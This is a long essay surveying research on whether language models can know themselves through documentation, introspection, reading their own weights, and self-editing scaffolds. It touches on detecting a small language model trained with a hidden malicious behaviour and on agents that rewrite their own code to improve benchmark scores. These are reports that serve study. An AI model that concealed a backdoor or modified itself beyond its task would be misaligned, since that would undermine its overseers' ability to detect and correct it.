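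Part of this reply is well supported. The network receives one list of numbers for "straw" and another for "berry", and neither list spells the word out. Whatever the model has learned about the spelling of "berry" must come from training, for instance from text in which people spell words. Tasks involving letters will therefore probably cause such a model more trouble than if it received each letter separately.

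As with 9.11 and 9.8, the documentation does not show what caused this mistake, since the model also receives "berry" as a token when it counts correctly. It may have recovered the right spelling and then miscounted. Or it may have repeated a familiar answer, since people who ask about the r's in "strawberry" often want to know whether to write one or two after the e, and the answer to that question is two.

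An experiment could help show whether tokenization caused the error. If the user types the word with a space between the letters, each letter will normally become its own token. If the model still answers "two", something else is at least partly responsible. If the error disappears, the tokenization explanation gains support, but the spaces also make the word look unfamiliar and may prompt the model to count step by step. Until someone runs such tests, the model can justifiably say only that it reads text in multi-letter tokens, that this makes letter-counting errors more likely, and that it may have contributed here. Doctors reason the same way about a smoker with lung cancer. They know that smoking causes the disease, but can say only that it probably caused this patient's case.

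The weaker statement can still be useful. A model that has understood the description should expect similar trouble with spelling a word backwards or finding its fifth letter, but no special trouble with finding a synonym. It could also write the letters out before counting them, or count them with a short program. These predictions and precautions would be evidence that it can apply the document to new cases.

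Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, uses the measure log *N* ÷ *C* to distinguish repeating facts from applying them. *N* is the number of independent outputs a system can produce, and *C* is the length of its complete description. A multiplication table needs a new entry for every multiplication, so its score falls towards zero as it grows. A rule for long multiplication stays the same length however large the numbers get, so its score rises without limit. According to Choi, only the second kind of system "knows" its domain.

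Li and colleagues report a case that looks more like a table entry. iFlytek's Spark model had once appeared to say that OpenAI developed it. By the time of their test, it answered every question about its identity with the same few sentences naming iFlytek. The answer was correct, but a stock reply is no evidence that the model could work out anything further from it. Choi's standard is too strict to adopt as it stands, since it implies that a circuit that correctly adds any two numbers up to a fixed length does not know addition, and that no patient knows her heart. Still, it suggests why a correct prediction about an unlisted case should count for more than any number of correct quotations.

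### An elephant poem and a temperature setting

So far the model has only read what others wrote about it. Comșa and Shanahan consider a model that also has something of its own to interpret. They propose a "lightweight" definition of introspection, under which a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process connects that state or mechanism to the report. The definition does not require the access to be immediate, and it leaves consciousness aside. They apply it to two cases involving Google's Gemini models.

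In the first example, Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model's account included brainstorming, picturing the animals on the savanna, choosing a rhyme scheme and revising. It also included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan grant that a charitable reader could match some of these steps to real events. "Thinking about" elephants might correspond to activations that represent the features of elephants, and the rhymes of the opening lines did influence the later ones. But they think it far more likely that the model was imitating the way human writers talk about their work, so they conclude that the account is not introspection.

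The second case concerns sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. The user's software sets it, and the model can't look it up. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its temperature, it usually replied that it had no temperature. They then added to the prompt that Gemini was a language model and therefore had one. In their low-temperature example, the model now reasoned its way to the right answer, but in their high-temperature example it gave a muddled reply and no estimate.

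The third prompt was more successful. The model had to write a sentence about elephants, then judge from that sentence whether the temperature was high or low. At the low setting it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth", called this simple and factual, and answered LOW. At the high setting it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents", noted the unconventional imagery, and answered HIGH.

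Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection. The temperature affected the style of the sentence, the model reasoned about the style, and that reasoning led to the report. They chose the examples to clarify a concept and did not measure accuracy, but they mention that the model's judgement was sometimes wrong.

On the documentary view, the temperature case shows how a general description and fresh evidence can work together. Any manual could explain that language models have a temperature and that a high one makes their text more erratic. The model's own sentence supplied the evidence about this occasion, which the "strawberry" example lacked. However, anyone else who read the sentence could have drawn the same conclusion, an objection that Song and colleagues have pursued with their own temperature experiments. Comșa and Shanahan note that a model could receive another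 model's conversation and continue as if it had taken part. They kept the sentence and the judgement within a single response partly for this reason. That makes it more likely that the model is judging its own text, but gives the model no evidence that an outsider would lack.

Whether this should count as introspection therefore depends partly on how the word is defined. A defender of the documentary view doesn't have to settle that question, because the patient's knowledge of her heart isn't introspective.

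### Moran's objection

The philosopher Richard Moran raises a different difficulty in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), which is that even a perfectly accurate report about one's own attitudes may leave something out. If someone asks a woman whether she believes it will rain, she normally answers by looking at the sky and making up her mind about the weather, rather than by looking inward.

Moran contrasts this with a patient in psychoanalysis who learns that she is angry with a dead parent for abandoning her. She accepts the analyst's evidence and does not doubt that she is angry. But when she thinks about the parent's death itself, she finds nothing that would justify anger. She knows about her anger the way the analyst does, and Moran describes her as estranged from it.

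A language model that reads its own test record would be in much the same position. The record might show that it abandons a third of its correct answers to legal questions when a user pushes back. The model could repeat this figure, and even predict when it will next give in, without considering whether a user's displeasure is a good reason to change its answer.

The reply is that a report only has to be accurate to be useful for explanation and prediction. The patient in analysis can use what she has learned to predict that a family funeral will go badly, whether or not she endorses her anger. Making up one's mind can even be a poor guide to what one will do. Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop. A friend who remembers his earlier resolutions may well predict his behaviour better than he does. Also, much of what a model can learn about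 itself from documents has nothing to do with attitudes. Nobody can settle by deliberating how many layers a network has or how its tokenizer splits a word, so a model cannot be estranged from such facts.

Moran's objection has more force for behaviour specifications, which describe values and commitments, although it is disputed whether language models have attitudes at all. Developers also use these documents in training, which can make the descriptions more accurate. If a user asks a coding agent whether it will leave the live database alone, an agent that has read its test record might correctly answer that agents like it do so 99 times out of 100. This is an excellent forecast, and the documentary view would count it as self-knowledge. But the user was probably asking for a commitment, which the agent has not given.

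## The case that self-knowledge needs access to internal states

Suppose a system card warns that a model often miscounts letters, and both that model and one from another company read it. Both can now predict that the described model will have trouble counting the letters in "strawberry". On the access view of self-knowledge, a model that reads about itself learns no more than another reader could learn about it from the same text.

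People who hold this view accept that the manual may be accurate and useful, but they object that the model would describe itself the same way whatever was happening inside it. If the developer fixes the miscounting with further training and forgets to update the card, both readers will wrongly keep predicting miscounts. A report that depended on the model's own states would change with them.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that if a model works out facts about itself by a method anyone could use, asking the model is no different in practice from asking an external evaluator. Developers already have evaluators, so they would gain from questioning the model only if it could tell them something an evaluator could not find out as easily.

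### A thermometer at the bedside

Song and colleagues imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. The man reads it and correctly concludes that he has a fever. Under Comșa and Shanahan's lightweight definition, this would be introspection, because the conclusion is accurate and the man's temperature caused it. Song and colleagues think it plainly isn't, since the experimenter can read the thermometer just as well.

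One definition of introspection in AI covers any process that gives information about a system's internal states more reliably than an outsider without special knowledge of the situation could get it using the same amount of computation or less. The process doesn't have to be perfectly accurate. A model that reports some state correctly 70 per cent of the time is introspecting if no outside method within that limit is right more than 60 per cent of the time. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with the weights and unlimited computing power could rerun the model and record every activation, so without the limit no model would qualify. Reading a manual fails the test because another model can read it using the same amount of computation.

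Because the standard is relative, a model can stop meeting it without changing internally. If an engineer invents a probe that measures some internal state accurately and with little computation, a model that used to count as introspecting that state no longer does. This is reasonable if the aim is to decide whether the model is worth asking, which is mainly how Song and colleagues defend their definition. It is less satisfactory as an account of what the model itself can do.

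Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, avoid this by specifying what the outsider knows. They say a model has strict privileged access to a quantity if its internal states encode the quantity and make it available to the model, while an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover it. They compare this to hunger, which a person can notice without watching her own behaviour, but which other people have to infer from her face, her words or some measurement. Although they call this access strict, their definition is in one respect easier to satisfy than that of Song and colleagues, whose third party may question the model as well as read its texts.

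### Guessing the temperature setting

Comșa and Shanahan's minimal case of introspection was a model that wrote a sentence about elephants and judged from it whether its sampling temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues suspected that such models were only judging how creative the sentence was. To test this, they asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft), requesting a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence. They ran each request three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1.

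All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, regardless of the actual setting. Three of them also reported a high temperature more often when the sentence was about a fictional creature.

To compare models with outsiders, Song and colleagues took the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above. They showed each sentence, with a description of the request behind it, to all four models and asked for a judgement. They could then compare the judgement a model made in the same response as its sentence with the one it made later, when it read the sentence as someone else's work, and with a different model's judgement. Accuracy was no better than random guessing, and the models that had just written the sentences did no better than the others.

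These models had no usable access to their temperature, but that probably reveals little about their access to internal states, because temperature is hardly an internal state. As *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* points out, separate sampling software applies it after the model has produced its probabilities. To detect the setting from inside, a model would have to detect that tokens it had given low probabilities kept appearing in its text. But it never receives its final probabilities as input. It can use cached results from earlier tokens, but those that come close to the final probabilities are in the late layers, where little computation remains to make use of them. A model might therefore fail this test and still have access to something it does carry internally, such as its leaning towards one answer.

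### When the prompt gives the state away

A test can also be flawed when the state it asks about is internal. Ji-An and colleagues computed labels for sentences from Llama models' own activations, showed the models these labelled sentences, and asked them to label new ones. The models did well, which seemed to show that they had access to their activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel tested whether the sentences alone were enough to predict the labels. They trained a simple classifier on the numbers that represent the words before the first layer processes them. In one version of the task, this classifier matched or beat Llama's accuracy, although it had no information about the later activations.

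In another version, the labels had followed the moral content of the sentences, so a model could succeed by sorting good deeds from bad. Singh and colleagues replaced them with labels based on an arbitrary pattern in Llama's activations. These still described Llama's internal state but no longer matched anything in the sentences' meaning. Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would have achieved by always choosing the more common label.

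They found the same weakness in a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a model had to report how strongly it held to a fact learned in training when the prompt contradicted that fact. A classifier given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted one of the test's three-way labels for Gemma-3-27B with 57 per cent accuracy, compared with 48 per cent for Gemma itself.

Aoki and colleagues told four Llama and Qwen models to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and gave them a score from 0 to 100 after each turn. A classifier calculated the score from the model's activations, measuring a quality such as positive sentiment, but the researchers told the models only to make it as high as possible. Since the words never changed, a model could raise its score only by changing its internal state.

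In the sentiment test, the middle-layer activations became more positive over the 50 turns whether the scores rewarded positive sentiment, rewarded negative sentiment or were random. Across all the models, layers and types of sentence, the feedback had a statistically significant effect in some settings, but the effects were small and inconsistent. These results are limited evidence against introspection because they concern control, and a person who knows she is hungry usually can't make the hunger go away.

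### Representing a state as a state

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel think privileged access would not be enough even if a model had it. They imagine a mechanism that makes a model print "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of its activations exceeds a threshold. The statement could be very reliable, and the internal state would directly cause it. But the mechanism might be no different from any other feature detector in the network. A model that labels a film review as negative also gets the label from its activations, and that isn't usually considered introspection.

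They therefore add a second condition, second-order computation, which requires the report to rest on a representation of another of the model's states. For example, "my answer was a guess" is about the process that produced an answer, unlike "the capital of Peru is Lima", which is about Peru. They draw on the philosopher William Ramsey to compare the threshold mechanism to the strip of two metals in a thermostat. The strip bends reliably as the room warms up, but calling the bend a representation of temperature explains nothing further unless the system uses it as a stand-in for temperature.

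Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test for this condition, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes anything a representation, but they describe evidence that would support it. A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and other parts of the model should use it, for example to hedge an answer. Researchers should also be able to separate it from its usual cue, large activations, by producing large activations without interference and interference without large activations. Singh and colleagues' concept injection experiment, which adds the pattern for a known concept to a model's activations, attempts this kind of separation.

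Singh and colleagues take their best illustration from programming. Any program uses the values in its memory, but a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. A language model uses its activations, since every layer takes the previous layer's results as input. The researchers doubt that it also has descriptions of those activations.

Computer scientists know how to build programs that can access their own internal states. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages Volume I*, Smith (1982) showed how a system could reason "effectively and consequentially" about its own inferential processes. He built this ability into a programming language, 3-Lisp. At any point, a 3-Lisp program could pause its task and receive, as ordinary data, the expression it was working on, the current values of its variables and an account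 of what it still had to do. If it found that a variable had no value, for instance, it could supply one and continue from the corrected state.

For this to work, the self-description has to stay causally connected to the running system. The description must change as the computation proceeds, and the computation must change when the program edits the description. Even an accurate printout of the language's source code would not be enough. A model's architecture description meets neither condition. It stays the same whether or not Llama compares 9.11 and 9.8 correctly, and changing "32 layers" to "40" in it leaves the model with 32. OpenClaw's agent comes closer, because editing its source files changes the scaffold it runs on, but this connection does not extend to the model's activations.

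Introspection probably requires only that a state affect its description, not that the description also affect the state. Someone can notice a headache without being able to cure it by revising her belief about it. The cached attention results at least give a language model a channel from its earlier activations to its later words, which is the direction the access view needs. But Smith deliberately built a facility that turned the state of the computation into a description. Ordinary training includes no step for building one, so researchers have to look for signs that one has developed anyway.

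### Models that predict their own answers

In *Looking Inward*, an early and influential search for signs of introspection, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could predict its own behavior better than another model could. They counted a fact as introspective if a model reports it correctly and a stronger model does not, even when given the first model's training data and the same question. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" would probably not qualify, because that fact is likely to be in the training data or the prompt.

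In one task from Binder and colleagues, the prompt lists Laos, Peru and Fiji and asks the model for the second letter of the country it would have named next. If it would have said "Togo", the correct reply is "o". The models could not write out any reasoning, so they had to work this out in their activations. Before fine-tuning, they did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common reply. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on sets of questions that were not in this training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent, and that of a Llama model with 70 billion weights rose from 26.4 to 48.5 per cent.

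The researchers used other models as the outsiders, training them on the same number of examples of the target's behaviour. GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour with 31.8 per cent accuracy, while Llama predicted its own with 48.5 per cent. Llama predicted GPT-4o's behaviour with 36.6 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted its own with 49.4 per cent. Because each model predicted itself better than the other did, the advantage can't have come from one model being better at prediction in general. More examples would not have closed the gap either, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama did not noticeably improve after 10,000. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

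Binder and colleagues also tested a case similar to the outdated system card. They took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these examples asked for a prediction. On questions where its behaviour had changed, the model's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting the old answers.

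However, the mechanism may be quite simple. Binder and colleagues suggest self-simulation, in which the model internally produces the answer "Togo" and then takes the second letter. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives the example of someone who has to say how she would answer if asked whether Lincoln was the 14th president. She can just think about Lincoln, without examining her beliefs, because the same knowledge would produce both her answer and her prediction of it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel accept that self-simulation gives a model privileged access but deny that it meets their second condition, since the simulated answer is about countries or presidents, not the model.

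Self-simulation would explain where the advantage disappears. The models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story they would write, and a model can't easily simulate a text of that length in a single forward pass. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when asked "Are you sure?", which matters more to users. Llama predicted its own behaviour on this question with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 per cent.

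The successes may also not meet the standard that Song, Lederman and colleagues proposed. A third party could type "Laos, Peru, Fiji" into Llama and look at the second letter of the reply. This takes about as much computation as asking for a prediction and is almost perfectly reliable, and Binder and colleagues themselves say that running the model would be simpler. Song, Lederman and colleagues nevertheless cite these results as evidence of privileged self-access, which makes sense only if the third party is not allowed to run the model.

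### Grammar and word prediction in 21 models

Binder's models needed special training before they showed any advantage. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for one in 21 open models without it. The models ranged from 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights. For grammar, the researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in one small respect, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences:

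direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The prompted measure uses a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?". It compares the log probabilities of the replies "1" and "2" in the same way and averages the result over both orders of the sentences. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its prompted preferences should follow its own direct preferences more closely than they follow another model's.

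Two models with similar preferences will predict each other fairly well, and every model is most similar to itself. A model can therefore seem to have special access to its own states when it is only benefiting from this similarity. Song and colleagues controlled for this by including closely related models, such as versions of OLMo that differ only in the random numbers used to start training. They counted a model's advantage in predicting itself as introspection only if it was larger than similarity would predict.

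The researchers found no evidence of introspection. The models usually picked the correct sentence by either measure, but the strength of their preferences on the two measures correlated only weakly, never above 0.25 even within a single model. After the researchers adjusted for similarity between models, models matched themselves slightly less well than expected. A second experiment, on choosing the better next word, gave the same result in Wikipedia text, news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words.

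The prompts in this study are about English, though, not about the model. A model can answer them from what it has read about grammar, without considering which sentence it would be more likely to write. The results give linguists good reason not to treat a model's stated judgements as a measure of its implicit grammar, which was one of the researchers' main concerns. They are less informative about how well a model would predict its own behaviour if asked. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better.

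### Introspect-Bench

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that models without any special training predict their own behavior better than other models can predict it. Its test, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks. A model predicts a particular word of its answer before writing it, and predicts the judgment it would reach on an ethical dilemma if it reasoned step by step. It also picks out which of several similar questions led to a given answer, and writes clues to a secret word for a fresh copy of itself to guess.

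The models in general predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, with a p-value of 0.021. This means that a gap at least as large would appear about 2 per cent of the time if there were no real difference. Part of the gap could come from shared habits. If a model associates "ebony" with pianos, it may offer that clue, and a copy with the same association will guess the word without either of them having examined anything. (The game was also too easy to separate the models, since nearly all scored above 90 per cent.)

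In the dilemma task, GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to the judgements it reached after reasoning than its quick answers were. Naphade and colleagues take this as proof that the model has access to its longer-term behaviour. But the prompt told the model to anticipate a careful, step-by-step process, so it may have considered the dilemma more carefully, which would bring its prediction closer to its considered judgement without it observing anything about itself. Their own analysis of a Qwen model gives some support to this explanation. Asking for a prediction spread that model's attention more evenly over the text, which they suggest leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma.

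The three studies differ in several respects that could account for their results:

| Study | Special training | What the model had to do | Adjustment for similar models | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | 30,000 examples | Predict a feature of its own short answer | No | 12.8 and 16.7 percentage points between GPT-4o and Llama |
| Song and colleagues | None | Judge grammar or choose a next word | Yes | None |
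| Naphade and colleagues | None | Four tasks of prediction, recognition and clue-giving | None reported | Present overall, p = 0.021 |

Training can explain most of the conflict between the 2024 results and the 21-model study, because Binder's models also did poorly before training. It can't explain why Introspect-Bench found an advantage. The difference in tasks may partly explain that advantage, since a model can simulate its next few words more easily than it can compare the probabilities of two whole sentences.

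But similarity between models could produce a self-advantage by itself. Before the adjustment, the models in the grammar study also matched their own probabilities better than those of unrelated models, by a small but statistically significant margin. The difference was no longer significant when the other model was a close relative. If Song and colleagues had compared each model only with models from other companies, they could have reported a self-advantage too. A fairer test would be to run the word-prediction task from Introspect-Bench on two versions of OLMo with different random starts. If each version still predicted itself better than it predicted the other, similarity would be a much less likely explanation.

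### Would people pass?

Critics of the access view can object that its standard would exclude much of what people know about themselves. A woman knows her blood group from a laboratory report and knows from her husband that she snores. If Gopnik and Carruthers are right, she even learns about many of her beliefs by interpreting evidence. The second-order condition looks just as demanding. Someone who answers whether she thinks it will rain by looking at the sky, as Moran describes, need not form any thought about her own mind.

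The usual reply is that these are definitions of introspection, not of self-knowledge in general. The woman knows that she snores, but she didn't learn it by introspecting. Song, Lederman and colleagues offer their definition as a practical one for AI and accept that it will not fit every intuition. Singh and colleagues aim theirs at the claim that language models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their hidden states. They acknowledge that other philosophers describe self-knowledge as inference, or as looking at the world to find out what one believes. They say the inferential account is easier to satisfy.

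This is a good reply, but anyone who makes it gives up the strong form of the access view, on which only reports that depend on internal states count as self-knowledge. Defenders of the documentary view can accept the reply, since they never claimed that reading a system card is introspection.

The remaining disagreement is about particular occasions. Suppose a system card correctly states that a model gets a third of legal questions wrong. The model can repeat the figure and be cautious about law in general. But to tell which of its answers are wrong, it needs information that the card does not contain. Some of that information may be in the questions themselves, where an outsider could use it just as well. The rest would have to come from how the model arrived at each answer.

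## What source code and weights leave unexplained

Unlike a system card, which omits what its writers didn't test or have room for, a model's source code and weights are complete. Together with the prompt and the random numbers used in sampling, they determine every token the model writes. A defender of the documentary view might therefore hope that a model could learn everything about itself by reading both. But the code and the weights contain very different things, which is easiest to see in a network with only one neuron.

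### One neuron, two functions

The neuron has two inputs, each either 0 or 1. It adds them and outputs 1 if the sum is greater than a threshold *t*:

output = 1 if x₁ + x₂ > *t*, otherwise 0

That line is the whole source code. Training sets the value of *t*, so the value belongs with the weights and doesn't appear in the code. The table shows what the neuron does with two possible values of *t*.

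| x₁ | x₂ | Sum | Output if *t* = 1.5 | Output if *t* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With a threshold of 1.5, the neuron computes AND, since it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. With a threshold of 0.5, it computes OR. Someone who has read only the code can't tell which function the neuron computes, so they could only guess its output for the inputs 0 and 1.

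The code does rule some things out. There are 16 ways to assign an output to each of the four input pairs, and this neuron can produce only four of them: AND, OR, always 1 and always 0. No threshold will make it output 1 only when exactly one input is 1. A language model's code sets similar limits. For example, the model can't produce a token outside its vocabulary or use text that no longer fits in its prompt. A model could predict some of its failures from these facts. But users mostly ask about differences within these limits, like the difference between AND and OR, or between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama.

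### Seventy billion weights

The neuron's documentation could include the missing number, but a large language model has too many weights for this. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes. Even if each weight needed only one token, a prompt of a million tokens would hold one weight in 70,000, and a decimal number usually takes several tokens. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) notes that a language model can't normally read its own weights. Other software loads them from a file, which companies that sell access to their models usually keep private.

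An agent with access to the weights file could read it in pieces or write programs to search it. It would then study the model with the same tools as any outside researcher, and would need to know what to look for.

Small networks can fit into a prompt. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of several image classifiers, about 125,000 numbers each. Claude had no tools, so it could not run the networks. From statistics stored in some of them, it correctly worked out that training had stopped after about three updates. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, it found that the last layer separated outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 from the other six. In the collection's standard order, those four classes are vehicles and the rest are animals.

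Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7, which did not affect the network's accuracy. Claude found the split at its new position but still named the classes in the standard order, so it labeled output 2 as birds when that output now stood for airplanes. It also mistook a nearly perfect classifier of satellite images for one trained on animal photographs. It named one output "frog", though that output was linked to a feature that responded most to trees. When Ahmed scrambled the weights, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, although its stated confidence fell from 90 to 45 per cent.

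Most of these results come from single runs with one model. Still, the mistakes are the kind the narration view predicts. Claude had the complete weights in its prompt and did correct arithmetic on parts of them, but it interpreted them using what it had learned about other networks. A model that read its own weights could make the same mistake, and the mistake would be harder to catch because a generic description of a language model would be mostly true of that model.

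### Compiled and trained networks

Human researchers with all of a model's weights can't simply read off an explanation either. The weights don't show what the result of each operation represents. To explain a behaviour, researchers look for a circuit, a group of components that together produce it. One well-known circuit helps GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". As Ahmed points out, circuit methods need activations from running the model, access to its internal states, or both. For example, Llama's weights are public, but Sandoval's study of the 9.11 error needed experiments on running copies to find that the attention step in layer 10 mattered.

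Compiled transformers are an exception. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models, and *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a human-written program into a transformer's weights. Because the researchers already know the program, they can check whether a method for interpreting networks recovers it. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024), Thurnherr and Riesen trained a separate model to recover the program from the compiled weights. It reproduced more than 30 per cent of the programs exactly, and over 70 per cent of the programs it produced did the same job as the originals.

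By 2026 some general-purpose language models could write the weights of a small network directly and work out from a small network's weights what it does. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a network that plays Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Astra wrote all 20,486 weights in a single reply without tools. The researchers then gave the weights to Claude Opus 5.5 and to Astra in separate sessions and asked for an equivalent Python program. Neither model could run the network, but both wrote programs that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. Both also noticed that the network had no connection to the bricks. It only predicts where the ball will land and moves the paddle there.

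In this case the weights were enough for an explanation, but Astra had written the network much as a compiler would. Only 815 of the weights were nonzero, and many of those were so large that the units worked like on/off switches. Ordinary training produced a network of the same size that used nearly all its weights, and their typical magnitude was 0.08.

Astra did much worse at reading trained networks. Goworek and colleagues trained some on three new games, and from the weights Astra recovered where things were on the board, which a simple heatmap also shows, but mostly missed how the games worked. It could pick out a small language model that had learned a hidden malicious behaviour during its training, and did so in 10 runs out of 10, but it never described the behaviour or found what triggered it. According to Ahmed, the MIT researchers who first reported Astra's ability found something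 similar. It couldn't tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, but it could when it was allowed to inspect their attention patterns. (The work by Goworek and colleagues took three days, and they call it preliminary.)

Compiled and trained weights both contain all the information that determines a network's behaviour, but they arrange it differently. In a compiled network, each step of the program has its own place in the weights, so a reader can follow the steps one at a time. Training does not require this separation, and a single trained weight may contribute to many behaviours. Language models get their weights from training, and *Tracr* states that its compiler will probably never produce a full language model.

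### Predicting oneself by running oneself

*Weight Oracles* (2026) describes an attempt to train a language model to work out what small networks do from their weights. The researchers first asked it to compute the result of one block of a network in a single forward pass. Its accuracy stayed at about 45 per cent. The block adds its result to its input, so the output resembles the input, and a classifier that ignored the weights could score 45.1 per cent. The language model had learned this shortcut. The researchers then divided the work into steps, running the language model five times for each forward pass of the small network and leaving the simpler operations to ordinary code. Ahmed reports that accuracy then reached as much as 99 per cent. The researchers concluded that the language model had enough access to the weights but had difficulty putting the operations together.

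By that stage the language model was effectively running the small network. Running itself this way would be far too slow to be practical. A model with 70 billion weights performs about one multiplication per weight for each token it processes. If it wrote out those multiplications at one token each, it would need about 70 billion forward passes to reproduce a single pass.

Running a copy of a model is far easier than working out its output from the code and weights. An agent with access to a second copy of its model can enter a prompt and see the reply. If the software always picks the most likely token, the copy should give the same answer, barring small differences in how hardware rounds numbers. Binder and colleagues found that models failed to predict the word count of their own replies, which a single run would have shown. The prediction takes as much computation as the behaviour it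 predicts, but it can still be useful. For example, an agent could try a risky command in a test environment before using it on a live database.

Each time a model runs a copy of itself, it learns only how the copy responds to one prompt. To learn how often it abandons correct answers under pressure, it would have to run many conversations, and anyone else could compile the same behavioural record. Running a copy also doesn't explain the mechanism behind a response. A second copy of Llama given the 9.11 question in the same layout will make the same mistake without revealing why.

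A forward pass always stops after a fixed number of operations, so anyone with the code, the weights and the prompt can calculate the result. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, does not rule this out, because it covers programs that may run forever and accept inputs of any length. It concerns properties of what those programs compute, such as whether a program ever answers "yes". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general method can decide correctly for every possible program whether it has the property.

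Even a question about many prompts can be decidable. Suppose someone asks whether any ten-token prompt would make a model begin its reply with "yes". With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ such prompts. Trying them all would take too much computation, but the number is finite, so Rice's theorem does not make the question undecidable. The theorem is more relevant to an agent that can write and run arbitrary programs for as long as it likes. Even for such an agent, it rules out only a method that works for every program, and many particular programs remain easy to predict.

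Some predictions a model makes about itself will be false however much documentation it has. For example, a user might tell a model to announce whether its next answer will be "yes" or "no", and then to give the opposite answer. If the model follows the instruction, its announcement will be false whichever word it picks. An outsider is better placed to predict the answer, because a prediction hidden from the model can still be right. The model isn't ignorant of anything, since it can truthfully say that it will contradict whatever it announces. The problem arises only because the announcement influences the answer, which is not the case for most questions about a model's behaviour.

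### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

A scaffold, which many researchers call a harness, is much easier to read than a set of weights because it is ordinary software and often short. The best evidence that a system can benefit from reading its own code comes from agents that edit their scaffolds while the model's weights stay fixed.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues started with a simple coding agent that had tools for running commands and for viewing and editing files. In each round, an agent read logs of its performance on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), proposed an improvement to its own code and implemented it. The system tested the new agent and added it to an archive if it could still edit code. Later rounds could start from any agent in the archive, including those that scored worse than their parents.

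After 80 rounds, the best agent could view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, and could make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one. The success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. When the original agent made all the edits instead, the gains soon levelled off, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at improving agents. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the approach by also making the procedure for generating improvements editable.

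Two systems from 2026 also have models edit the scaffold they run on. The table gives success rates, in per cent, on tasks whose logs the agents did not read, except for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which does not set such tasks aside.

| System | Model | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | o3-mini | Polyglot (several programming languages) | 14.2 | 30.7 |
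| Self-Harness | MiniMax M2.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 40.5 | 61.9 |
| Self-Harness | GLM-5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| Xu's system | GLM-5.3 | Average of five | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Xu's system | GPT-5.6 Sol | Average of five | 55.7 | 60.6 |
| Xu's system | GPT-5.6 Luna | Average of five | 46.5 | 37.2 |

The figures in *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) are probably somewhat optimistic, because the system also used results on the separate tasks to decide which edits to keep.

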